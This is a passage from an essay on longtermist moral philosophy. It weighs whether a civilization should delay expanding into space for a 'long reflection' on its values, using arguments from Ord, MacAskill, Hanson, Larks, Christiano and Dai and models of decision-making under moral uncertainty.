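Moral progress at the pace assumed in the stopping rule's worked example would be too slow to detect in the surveys of philosophers. Suppose a quarter of philosophers hold the correct view today, and each year 0.1% of the others adopt it. After eleven years, support would have risen by 0.8 percentage points. The 2020 comparison used 648 philosophers, so sampling error alone could shift a result by about four points. Yet after ten thousand years, nearly everyone would hold the correct view.

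Aimless drift would look much the same at first. If support for a view moved up or down at random by about two points every decade, it would typically be about 20 points from where it started after a thousand years. After ten thousand years, it could be 60 points or more away, enough to turn almost any majority into a minority. People might then be just as confident in their views as if they had made steady progress.

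Steady moral progress would justify a long wait, but drift would endanger a civilization whose values are already mostly good. Eleven years of nearly flat survey results can't show whether values are improving or drifting.

A waiting civilization could collect better evidence than this. It could ask several isolated communities to consider the same questions, give them the arguments in different orders, and see after a few centuries whether they agreed. Their agreement would be stronger evidence than agreement among countries that had copied or coerced one another, as many did when they abolished slavery. But the communities might still share a bias that isolation couldn't remove, because none of them would include a burrower.

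## Arguments about what centuries of waiting would do to values

Researchers can't track values over a thousand years, so predictions about how such a long wait would change them rest mostly on arguments about how people and ideas behave. Nearly all of these arguments concern one proposal, the long reflection.

### Security, reflection, achievement

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord divides humanity's future into three stages. People first reach *existential security*, a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. In the second stage, the long reflection, they work out which of the futures open to them would be best. They begin to pursue that future only in the third stage, for example by settling other galaxies. Ord wants people to be confident of the broad shape of what they are aiming at before each bold step they may be unable to reverse, but he doesn't require a complete moral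 theory before the third stage begins.

Proposed lengths for the wait range from centuries to a million years, according to the EA Forum entry. Ord has since said that thousands of years would be ideal, and that he calculated millions only as an upper bound, beyond which the delay would start to lose appreciable fractions of the future.

These lengths mostly reflect how much time a civilization can spare, since nobody knows how long moral questions take to answer. MacAskill's comparison with choosing a career is also based on the time available. If civilization lasts a billion years, ten thousand years is the same fraction of that time as 48 minutes of an 80,000-hour career.

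### Why a wait might improve values

In the 2018 interviews that MichaelA collected, MacAskill gives the example of Aristotle, who was brilliant and morally serious but still defended slavery. He wants the waiting society to avoid committing to any one method of moral inquiry and to seek conditions that look good on almost any view, such as more time, higher intelligence, greater empathy and a better understanding of the world. AI systems could supply arguments and even new moral experiences, but people would keep the final judgement, at least at first. He thinks it would be reckless to tell a machine to figure out what is right and then do it.

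He also considered dividing the universe equally among ten billion people and letting them trade. He imagined each person getting a thousand galaxies, though by Ord's count of reachable galaxies each would get two. He worried that if there is a correct moral view, many of the owners might miss it.

Ord is optimistic because morality improved over the past three thousand years, even though few people were free to think about it and most of those few were out of touch with one another. He thinks people should reach good values if they remove the traps they could get stuck in and allow enough time.

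*For A Deep Reflection* also argues that if more reflection didn't improve big decisions, less reflection probably would, because the present amount is unlikely to be exactly right. Hardly anyone wants to think less before settling the galaxies. But this argument only supports some increase in reflection. The best amount could be thirty years, and waiting ten thousand years would change a society in many ways besides giving it more time to think.

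### What convergence would have to be

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether most people with power would come to agree on what is good and pursue it. The convergence would have to be widespread, accurate and motivating. The last condition is demanding because people would have to want whatever is best, even if it turns out to be something they don't care about now. Someone devoted to freeing the burrowers fails this condition if they would carry on unchanged after learning that something else mattered far more.

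If convergence were this strong, even a global dictator might well reflect, discover the good and bring it about. A surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay believed this.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think present moral agreement gives little reason for hope. Views that agree about health and wealth today could diverge once everyone has plenty of both. People have also done very little reflecting so far, and small differences between their views could grow as they do more. Similarly, two walkers who leave the same spot on headings five degrees apart are less than a metre apart after ten metres, but nearly nine kilometres apart after a hundred kilometres.

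If moral realism is true, there is a single correct moral view to discover, but Moorhouse and MacAskill expect most people to find it strange, even alien. Philosophers disagree about whether believing that an act is wrong automatically gives a person some motive to avoid it. If it does, people may choose not to learn unwelcome truths, and the fleet's designers might refuse to attend a lecture on burrower suffering. If it doesn't, people may learn the truth and carry on as before, so the designers might attend the lecture, agree with it and still leave the mines open.

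If antirealism is true, each person has to reflect in their own way. They must decide how to resolve contradictions among their values, how much weight to give simplicity, and how far from their present views they are willing to move. Even two people who both became hedonists would have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. Suppose the details come down to twenty independent questions, and two people have a 90% chance of agreeing on each. The chance that they agree on all twenty is

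0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%.

People with similar upbringings would probably do better than this, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think shared human preferences are far too weak to settle so many details.

Their case against convergence seems stronger under antirealism than under realism. Strangeness alone need not stop a true moral view from spreading, since people have come to act on moral claims that most of their ancestors would have found bizarre, such as the claim that nobody may own another person.

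Better advisers may not lead people to agree either. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to carry out a programme rather than whether it is wrong. People might use superintelligent advisers in the same way. A wiser version of a person might also be unable to explain its conclusions to their present self. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

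However, waiting can be worthwhile without full convergence. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether the future will achieve most of what is possible, and they put more hope in trade between groups that still disagree than in convergence. A safe civilization needs only a tiny rise in its value share to make up for the delay, and agreement about the burrowers alone could provide that rise.

Even people who would converge in good conditions might never get those conditions. Competition could determine the future without anyone choosing it. An idea could be so attractive, and so good at discouraging doubt, that nobody who adopted it ever gave it up. Or an early decision could lock in the outcome before people had finished thinking. Critics of the long reflection argue that waiting could make these failures more likely.

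### Who would enforce the wait, and who would end it

Hanson objects that irreversible change is ordinary. Many people make small choices that push in the same direction, and within a few decades these add up to changes that society could reverse only with enormous difficulty. Preventing such changes for centuries would require much stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing a few exceptional events, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic. Hanson thinks this coordination would deserve the name "world government".

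He also expects that people who grew up in a static world devoted to debating values would get used to it, and that many would come to see it as ideal. If ending the wait required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it forever.

Vetoes can cause long delays even if nobody wants the wait to be permanent. Suppose twenty groups must all agree to end it, they vote once a century, and each independently has an 80% chance of saying yes. All twenty would agree in about one vote in 87, so the wait would continue for around 8,700 years on average, even though every group was broadly in favour of leaving. If one group has come to love the static order and always votes no, the wait would never end.

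Leaving aside the value of life at home, an endless wait is as bad as a catastrophe that ends the civilization, because the fleet never launches in either case. The same limits on acceptable risk therefore apply to both.

Ord replied to Hanson in 2026, in the comments on Wei Dai's essay *The Long (Self-)Correction*. He called a ban on all new technology a straw man, since neither he nor MacAskill has proposed one. They would delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or scattering humanity across the galaxy, until people had found a safe way to take each one. Ord also doesn't want a formal structure for the reflection, because it might trap people in its designers' mistakes.

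This reply removes much of the need for an intrusive government, although someone would still have to stop every group that tried to launch. But it leaves the waiting society's values less protected. If everything except a few radical technologies can change, families, economies and beliefs will keep changing for thousands of years, and nothing ensures that they will improve.

### Thinking without a test

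Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts that people can make progress in moral philosophy away from the situations that give rise to moral questions. He also doubts that there is a single best future to find, or that a society could keep up the effort for ten thousand years without harming its members. He questions why people who did manage to sustain such a project would ever want to stop.

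*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, a 2022 post by the forum writer Larks, explains how isolation could damage a society's values. An idea can spread because it is true or because it helps the people who hold it survive. It can also spread because it is enjoyable to believe, makes believers look good or leads them to punish doubters. In the past, tribes whose beliefs stopped them hunting well went hungry, and firms that misunderstood their customers lost money. A society without war, growth or settlement would lose most of these checks. People would still try to choose ideas by reasoning, but ideas that spread for reasons unrelated to truth or survival would face less resistance.

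Larks also expects politics to become more dishonest. When an economy grows, most people can become better off together, but without growth, one group can gain only at another's expense. Each side then starts from the conclusion that it deserves more and uses moral arguments to get it.

An obvious objection is that war and commerce test beliefs about the physical world but not moral beliefs. The Romans, for example, built excellent aqueducts but kept slaves. Larks answers that engineering and trade train people to follow an argument and accept unwelcome results, and that people can use the same habits in ethics. That may be so, but moral beliefs are still checked much less strictly than engineering, because a bridge falls down if its designer is wrong, while a mining company with mistaken moral views about burrowers still makes a profit.

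MacAskill proposes a different check in passages that Larks quotes from *What We Owe the Future*. He would keep many different societies and let people move fairly freely between them, because where people choose to live is evidence about which societies are better. He would also discourage lying and brainwashing, and limit the size of any country that might conquer the rest.

These aims can conflict. If a popular country reaches its population limit, it has to turn migrants away, and migration stops providing evidence. A country might also be pleasant because it lives off others, as in Larks's example of a happy society that has no children and survives by attracting the children of its neighbours. Migration also reveals only the preferences of those who can leave, which excludes the burrowers.

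A reader of Larks's essay adds that a comfortable wait might produce different kinds of people. Many dedicated altruists get their sense of purpose from desperation about problems around them. In a society that believed it had solved or postponed every urgent problem, moral inquiry might feel more like working on a novel than a mission. The reader doesn't say whether this would be good or bad. It could make people calmer judges, but the abolition of slavery depended heavily on impassioned people.

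### Drift when cultures stop dying

Hanson's more recent *Our Big Oops* makes a broader claim, which applies to the present world as well as to a planned wait. It compares a culture to a car that stays on the road only if its driver can correct the steering fast enough. Three hundred years ago there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures. War, famine or disease soon destroyed any that adopted harmful customs, and neighbours with better customs took their place. Today cultures hardly ever die, and there is something close to a single worldwide elite culture, which changes fast. Hanson expects its deepest norms to drift, partly at random and partly back towards tendencies that earlier cultures had suppressed, such as laziness and selfishness.

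*Abstraction Worsens Drift* suggests that modern values are especially hard to pass on accurately because they are abstract. A child can copy a ritual exactly, but has to infer an ideal such as fairness from what other people do, and different children infer different things. If Hanson is right, a society that spent millennia refining abstract principles could find them especially hard to hand down.

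The waiting civilization is peaceful and rich and decides as one body, so it has the features that worry Hanson. But he measures cultures by whether they survive and grow, and a culture can do both while being cruel. One reader asks whether drift might be good, since most people in 1500 would have been horrified to see women voting. If one community freed its burrowers and its mines became less productive, the kind of selection Hanson wants to restore might eliminate that community and spare the rest. Hanson answers that people whose way of life dies out can't achieve any of their other aims either.

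His remedies would reduce the influence of moral reflection. In *Your Conscience Is Not a Moral Oracle*, he proposes that people choosing moral stances give less weight to conscience and more to market estimates of their society's future success. In one version, a society would pursue a measurable goal, such as hastening the date when a million people live in space. That society would use settlement to keep its values healthy, whereas the long reflection would postpone settlement until its values were healthy.

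But selection would continue during a wait. *Our Big Oops* notes that small religious groups such as the Amish double in number about every twenty years. At that rate, they would grow nearly 33,000-fold in three centuries. Even a group that starts as one person in a thousand and grows only 0.1% a year faster than everyone else would make up about 96% of the population after ten thousand years.

*Notes on the possibility of moral progress* treats selection as the main danger. Given enough time, selection would favour the belief that the right thing to do is to spread one's own genes, so people need to solve ethics before that happens. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a more hopeful version, in which patient altruists save more, have more children and gradually come to own most of the world. But patience would give the same advantage to people with any other goal, including fanatics.

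Larks and Hanson fear that there would be too little selection during a wait, while *Notes on the possibility of moral progress* warns that there would be too much. Both could be right, since ten thousand years without war would remove selection through war but leave plenty of time for faster-growing groups to outnumber the rest. A civilization could prevent this by controlling how fast groups grow, but it would then need something closer to the government that Hanson warns against.

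### Separating thought from rivalry

Christiano suggests a way to avoid choosing between a pause and a race. He distinguishes *deliberation*, in which people work out what they want, from *competition*, in which they try to gain money, power or territory. Competition pushes people to adopt whatever views help them win. Stopping all competition would be very hard, so he proposes keeping it from influencing what people conclude about their values. Two rivals could each have trustworthy AI systems defend them and earn money for them while they took their time over their values. Each rival would later tell its systems how to use what they had gained.

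With the fleet, each faction could send craft that claim galaxies and then wait for instructions from home, so nobody would have to stop the others from launching.

Christiano sees problems with his own proposal. People learn from talking to each other, but they also use conversation to manipulate, so rivals who deliberate together are still competing. Competition would also normally reduce the influence of a community that reasons badly, but under his proposal such a community would keep its galaxies and could waste them all.

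In a discussion with Christiano, Wei Dai argued that Europeans spread Enlightenment habits of inquiry largely by conquest, and that other societies adopted them to avoid being conquered or to become as rich. Without that pressure, Dai thinks standards of reasoning could drift like fashions in clothing. Christiano replied that he sees little evidence of permanent decline. He worries more that people will use new technology to bind themselves to a view too early, and he would restrict some commitments of that kind.

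Dai and Christiano also guessed how much of the future's potential value people will lose by deliberating badly. Dai said it could easily be more than half. Christiano guessed about 10% from mistakes that the wisest people now alive could avoid, and another 10% from harder ones. He thought competition might prevent perhaps half of the avoidable losses, so on his figures removing competition would lose about 5% of potential value. For a civilization that now has a q of 0.1, that loss is small compared with the value of a real chance to think.

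### Correcting people as well as plans

Dai has argued since 2019 that the difficulty of philosophy is itself a danger. A good future might turn out not to depend on solving the hardest problems, but he thinks it would be unwise to rely on that. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, he suggests that the phrase "long reflection" makes the task sound too easy, as if people lacked only time. He thinks people are bad at philosophy without realising it, are easy to manipulate, and often use morality to compete for status. He is hopeful only because humans have somehow made progress on such faults over very long periods. He therefore wants to preserve the conditions for that progress and to give nobody the power to end it permanently.

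Ord regards the two proposals as parts of the same thing, but he and Dai disagree about the order of events. Dai doubts that a civilization can be secure before it has corrected most of its faults, because overconfident people could end the process early or send it in a direction they can't reverse. Ord would deal with the current urgent dangers first, and expects later traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice them. Dai's concern seems more serious for the waiting fleet. Its civilization has already ended war and disease, but the majority who think the plan needs no review could vote to launch at any time.

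One reader of Dai's essay doubts that any procedure for reflection can be trusted completely, partly because people have little experience of the situations they most need to judge. The reader imagines a teenager who wants to be a doctor to please their parents, trains for ten years and hates the job within a month. The reader thinks a civilization could make a similar mistake by filling the universe with blissful minds, with nobody left to regret it. The reader advises moving forward a little, seeing what happens and thinking again.

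For the fleet, that could mean settling a few nearby stars while the other craft stayed in dock. Messages would take years instead of millions of years, so people at home could watch how the plan worked and change it. This would provide the real situations that Stocker thinks moral inquiry needs, and the rest of the fleet would be delayed no longer than in an ordinary wait. But it could create more burrowers before anyone had established whether they suffer, so the first settlements would have to leave them out.

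The same reader considers holding later generations to the values people had in 2026, in case a fanatical movement takes over the world. The reader recognises that this would prevent values from improving as well as from getting worse, since earlier civilizations would have used such a rule to keep wives obedient to their husbands.

### Years instead of millennia

Most of these dangers grow with the length of the wait. If AI could do a thousand years' worth of reflection in a few years, as *For A Deep Reflection* expects, there would be little time for fertility to change the population or for people to become attached to a static order.

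Ord, though, meant the long reflection to take place before anyone built superintelligence. He thinks people could get much of the help they need from narrower and safer tools, without accepting the risks of building a superintelligence just to think faster. The quick version would therefore require one of the steps he wants people to postpone.

Faster thinking also leaves less chance to notice errors. A reader of *For A Deep Reflection* warns that any step of reasoning may be wrong, so a long argument that nobody checks against the world is likely to fail. If each step has a 1% chance of containing an unnoticed error, an argument of 100 steps has a 37% chance of being sound, and one of 500 steps has less than a 1% chance. Independent teams could catch some of these errors, but not the ones they shared.

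### Four paths for the value share

During a wait, q could rise, stay flat, drift at random or fall. Ord expects it to rise if people stay free to disagree and nothing traps them. It would stay flat if philosophy made no progress in isolation, as Stocker fears, or if people found the truth and didn't care, as Moorhouse and MacAskill worry. Hanson thinks drift depends on how many independent cultures there are and whether failing ones disappear. Larks thinks q could fall if ideas were no longer tested against reality. Christiano would also consider whether rivalry influences what people conclude, and Dai would consider whether anyone has the power to stop the process.

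Random drift can lower expected q even when values are as likely to move one way as another. If drift continues long enough, the starting point stops mattering, and expected q becomes the average over all the views the civilization might come to hold. Suppose value is fragile, and one view in a hundred would realise half of attainable value while the rest would realise none. The average is then 0.005, so a civilization that starts with a q of 0.1 can expect to lose 95% of that. If value is easily achieved and the average view would realise 0.8, a civilization that starts at 0.95 can expect to lose about a sixth.

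The table compares the four paths after ten thousand years. On the rising path, reflection closes 0.1% of the remaining gap to the ceiling each year. The ceiling is 0.5 in the fragile case and 1 in the easy case. On the falling path, q shrinks by 0.01% a year. The loss from delay is too small to show.

| Path of q during the wait | Value is fragile, q starts at 0.1 | Value is easily achieved, q starts at 0.95 |
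|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0.5 | 1 |
| Flat | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| Drifting at random | 0.005 | 0.8 |
| Falling | 0.037 | 0.35 |
| Average if all four are equally likely | 0.16 | 0.77 |

If the four paths are equally likely, the civilization that starts at 0.1 should wait and the one that starts at 0.95 should leave. If the three unhelpful paths remain as likely as each other, the first civilization should wait if the chance of rising is above about 12%, and the second should wait only if it is above about 83%.

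## Deciding while unsure which moral view is right

A civilization that doesn't know whether its values will rise, drift or fall can average over those paths, because each gives a value share on the same scale. Averaging over moral views is harder because they don't share a unit of value, yet someone unsure which view is right still has to choose. On the total view, waiting ten thousand years loses little value. With a 1% discount rate, the same wait is disastrous, as it is on some person-affecting views if the launch would also bring life-saving medicine.

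### Weighing stakes as well as credences

The simplest policy is to follow whichever view seems most likely to be right. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, point out that the result then depends on how one counts views. Someone with 10% credence in egoism and 90% in utilitarianism, split evenly between ten versions, would have to act as an egoist, because each version gets only 9%. The policy also ignores how much is at stake according to each view.

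MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, defend a different policy. An option's *choiceworthiness* on a given view is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that view is right. Expected choiceworthiness is the average over views, weighted by one's credence in each:

p₁C₁ + p₂C₂ + … + pₙCₙ.

Suppose a civilization has 60% credence in a person-affecting view, on which launching now is better by 1 unit, and 40% credence in the total view, on which waiting is better by 10. Waiting has the higher expected value, by 4 − 0.6 = 3.4 units, even though launching is more likely to be right. People reason the same way when they insure a house that will probably never burn down.

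### Why large populations dominate

*Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* (Greaves and Ord 2017) shows what follows from weighting each moral view's stakes by one's credence in that view when a choice affects enormous numbers of people. On the total view, the stakes grow without limit as the population grows. They level off on the view that only average wellbeing matters, and on views that count only people alive now. With enough people, the total view therefore determines the choice at any credence above zero.

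Their example is a choice about whether to settle space at all. Settlers could reach 100,000 planets, and each settlement would last 200,000 years with a tenth of Earth's population and half its quality of life. To launch the settlers, everyone now alive would have to accept a 10% lower quality of life for a century. In units of a year of life on Earth as it is now, the gain is

100,000 × 200,000 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 1 billion,

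and the cost is 0.1 × 100 = 10. Someone torn between the total view and a person-affecting view should therefore favour settlement unless their credence in the total view is less than about a hundred-millionth of their credence in the other.

The comparison is even more one-sided for the timing of the fleet. Suppose a launch would also add 1,360 years to the lives of eight billion people, all of whom would otherwise die during the wait. Waiting would lose them about 10¹³ years of life. If ten billion people could live around each of the 10²² reachable stars for a billion years, attainable value is about 10⁴¹ years of life. Raising q by one percentage point then adds 10³⁹ years, which is 10²⁶ times as many as the eight billion people would lose.

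However, on the total view, the loss from waiting is small only in relative terms. If q is 0.1, a ten-thousand-year wait loses about 2 × 10³⁴ years of life in distant galaxies, which is also far more than the living lose. So the total view's dominance doesn't in itself favour waiting. If waiting would make values worse, the total view would favour launching now just as decisively.

The stakes on critical-level views also grow with the population, as they do on the total view. Greaves and Ord show that splitting credence among several of these views is equivalent to holding a single view with their average threshold, weighted by credence. A civilization with equal credence in the total view, which has a threshold of 0, and a view with a threshold of 2 should therefore act as though the threshold were 1. Filling the galaxies with people at a wellbeing of 1 would then have no value.

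Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, adds views on which suffering counts and happiness doesn't. For the fleet with a one-in-ten chance of disaster, expansion is worth 0.08 on the total view and about −0.10 if only the disaster counts. If the two views get equal credence, the average is −0.01, so the fleet should not leave. If ten thousand years of reflection halved the chance of disaster, the average would rise to 0.04. Both views favour waiting that long for this reduction in risk, though they disagree about whether the fleet should ever leave.

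### Averaging over discount rates

One possibility can dominate in a similar way when someone is unsure how much to discount the future. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, argued that one should average the discount factors (the weights each rate gives to a later benefit), not the rates. The weights from higher rates shrink towards zero faster, so over a long enough period the lowest rate determines almost all of the average.

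With equal credence in a δ of zero and a δ of 1% a year, the weight of a benefit t years from now is

A(t) = ½ + ½ × exp(−0.01t).

The combined discount rate is the speed at which this weight is shrinking, as a proportion of itself.

| Years from now | Weight of a benefit | Combined yearly rate | Share of the weight from the zero-rate view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5% | 50% |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.27% | 73% |
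| 500 | 0.503 | 0.007% | 99.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.50002 | 0.00005% | 99.995% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | practically 0 | practically 100% |

Averaging the discount rates would give a constant rate of 0.5%, and a benefit in ten thousand years would have a weight of only 2 × 10⁻²². Averaging the discount factors instead gives that benefit a weight of one half. Reducing the credence in a zero rate to 1% hardly changes the outcome, because the zero-rate view would still supply most of the weight after about 460 years.

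In the worked example of the stopping rule, reflection raises q by 0.4% in the first year, which is less than the combined rate of 0.5% at the start. Under the rule, a civilization should therefore launch immediately, but that would be a mistake. The expected value of launching, q × A, starts at 0.1, falls to about 0.094 after a century, recovers by about year 230 and reaches 0.25 after 13,600 years. A civilization that stopped waiting after a century because the expected value had only fallen would launch near the low point.

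Weitzman's argument concerns uncertain returns on investment, which depend on more than pure time preference, but it extends to uncertainty about δ itself. *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Discounting* finds that, in a model of climate damage, even an infinitesimal probability of rates near zero can make the expected harm approach infinity.

### Putting views on one scale

The calculations so far assume that the views assign the same value to something, although nothing in the views requires this. In these calculations, the total view and the person-affecting view give the same value to a year of life for someone alive now, and both discounting views count a headache today as equally bad.

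Suppose we instead scale the discounting views so that a headache ten thousand years from now is equally bad on each. A headache today is then about 10⁴³ times as bad on the 1% view as on the zero-rate view, so the 1% view determines whether to launch. Today is the more natural point of comparison because people deciding now can at least imagine their own headaches, but a defender of the 1% view could fairly ask why that should settle a moral question. Even a modest change of scale would reverse the answer in the worked example, where launching now would beat waiting 13,600 years if every unit of value on the 1% view counted more than four times as much.

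Another way to set the scale is to give each view equal influence, for example by treating the gap between its best and worst options as one unit. If the only options are launching now and waiting 13,600 years, each view has one unit at stake, and the choice follows the view with more credence. This prevents any view from dominating, but it discards the information about stakes that made averaging attractive. Greaves and Ord find that large populations can still dominate under some methods of this kind, though less easily. Some philosophers deny that such comparisons between theories are meaningful.

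### Small credences in vast stakes

Critics call a decision rule *fanatical* if a tiny credence in enormous stakes can override everything else. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, give the example of someone who is almost certain that insects can't suffer. Under such a rule, this person still spends nearly all their time and money helping insects, because about 10¹⁹ of them are alive at any time.

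In the fleet example, the total view would prevail even with a credence of one in 10²⁶. Letting so small a credence decide looks clearly fanatical, but hardly anyone who has studied the question can be that sure the total view is false. Greaves and Ord suggest a credence of at least about 1% in the total view and related views. They argue that acting on such a credence is more like buying insurance than like handing your wallet to a stranger who promises unlimited happiness in return.

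This seems right about the total view, but the same rule would also let much stranger views influence the decision. Someone could propose that every grain of dust suffers when settlers disturb it, and a credence of one in a billion in that view might then be enough to rule out expansion. Avoiding fanaticism has drawbacks too. Newberry and Ord cite a result by Nick Beckstead that any way of handling uncertainty must be reckless about tiny probabilities, be too timid about large gains, or rank options inconsistently from one choice to the next.

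### A parliament of moral views

Bostrom (2009) suggested imagining that a parliament makes the decision, with delegates for each moral view in proportion to one's credence in it. The delegates negotiate and then vote. A view doesn't get extra delegates because more is at stake according to it, but its delegates can give way on matters they care less about in return for getting what they want on others.

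With simple majority voting, a view with 51% of the delegates would never need to negotiate. In Newberry and Ord's version, the delegates therefore believe that a lottery will choose the winner, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. This gives even a large majority a reason to offer small groups something they can support. In fact, the option with the most votes wins, so an option that almost everyone hates cannot win by chance.

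Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make the bargaining precise by borrowing a solution from economics. For two views with credences p₁ and p₂, one chooses the option that maximises

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂,

where u is an option's score on each view and d is the score if negotiations fail. Doubling all the scores on one view doesn't change which option wins, so the method needs no common scale.

### Medicine soon, distant galaxies later

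Suppose a civilization must decide how fast to develop life-saving medicine and when to launch its fleet. On a person-affecting view, developing the medicine fast is worth 9 points and launching early is worth 1. On the total view, a long wait for better values is worth 9 points and developing the medicine more slowly and carefully is worth 1. If negotiations fail, each view gets 0. The last column applies the formula with equal credence in the two views.

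| Plan | Person-affecting score | Total-view score | Bargaining score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast medicine, early launch | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Fast medicine, long wait | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Slow medicine, early launch | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Slow medicine, long wait | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Coin toss between each view's favourite plan | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The best bargain is to give people alive today the medicine quickly and postpone distant settlement, as long as each view has at least 10% credence.

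The bargain could also satisfy someone who discounts the future at 1% a year. At that rate, nearly all the value of expansion lies in nearby stars, so the civilization could settle those early and leave other galaxies for later. Judged by the total view, early settlement would put at risk only a small part of one galaxy out of 20 billion, provided the nearby settlers didn't launch fleets of their own.

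### What would break the bargain

The delegates have to consider both questions together. If they settled each separately, with equal credences and no trading, a fair coin would decide each one, and both views would score 5 on average instead of 9. But combining decisions soon becomes unmanageable. Taken to its limit, it would mean a single vote on every choice one will ever face, which Newberry and Ord consider too complex to offer much practical guidance.

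The bargain also depends on what would happen without it. If the civilization would otherwise develop the medicine fast and launch early, the person-affecting view already gets all 10 points, and its delegates have no reason to accept 9. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see no obvious way to decide what counts as a failure to agree when one person holds all the views. The question is easier for a real civilization because it may already have a launch date.

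No bargain is possible if the medicine and the launch both come from a superintelligence that nobody can control. Even a controllable system might be dangerous. If fast development carried a 20% risk of extinction and waiting would raise q to 0.5, the bargain would give an expected q of 0.4. If the risk were 80%, the expected q would be 0.1, no better than launching today under the present values of the worked example.

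The bargain could also break down over time, because once people have the medicine, the person-affecting view gives no further reason to keep it. The wait would outlast everyone who agreed to it, and later generations might have different credences, so the civilization would need a commitment that lasted thousands of years.

Some moral views conflict so directly that splitting resources between them achieves little. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) describes a donor torn between the total view and the view that creating people is wrong. If the donor splits the money between a fertility programme and a contraception programme, the two cancel out. Spending it on mosquito nets would be better on both views. Similarly, someone who thinks any large expansion is worse than nothing can't agree with someone who holds the total view about launching,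 but both could support research into whether burrowers suffer.

Bargaining may not be better than averaging overall. In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred a form of expected choiceworthiness, the averaging approach. In the version published in 2024, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, they say it is an open question which approach is better.

### Why combined views tend to be fussy

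A civilization may also be unsure whether value is fragile, as fussy views hold, or easily achieved, as easygoing views hold. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that an even split between the two will usually give a combined view closer to the fussy side than to the midpoint.

They consider three views: one with no limit on value, one with only an upper limit, and one with both an upper and a lower limit. If the views are scaled so that all three give the same value to the gap between extinction and the best feasible future, a guaranteed common-sense utopia is worth about 0.53, which counts as mostly great. But this scale makes the weight of the unlimited view depend, strangely, on how large we think the universe is. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe was more than a billion times larger than people had thought. Someone using this scale would have had to give the unlimited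 view less than a billionth of its previous weight, even in choices whose effects had not changed.

Both methods that Moorhouse and MacAskill find more plausible make that gap larger on the unlimited view, which is fussy, than on the others. Suppose the fleet's present values have a q of 0.95 on an easygoing view and 0.1 on a fussy one, with equal credence in each. If the stakes are equal, the combined q is 0.525, and a perfect correction would increase it by about 90%. If the stakes are ten times as high on the fussy view, the combined q is about 0.18, and a perfect correction would increase it by about 460%.

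The scale used can also reverse the choice between a safe option and an ambitious one. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a safe option that has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, with the remaining 10% split between the best future and extinction, to an ambitious option that has a 70% chance of the best future and a 10% chance of dystopia. The ambitious option is much better than the safe one under one of their methods, but far worse than extinction under another.

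Another proposed reply applies the idea of bargaining to the size of the universe. Before learning how large it was, supporters of unlimited value would have traded away their influence in smaller universes, perhaps including ours, for more influence in the larger ones, where they could create the most value. On this view, they should have little say over the fleet. It isn't clear, though, why a trade nobody made should bind people who already know how many galaxies they can reach.
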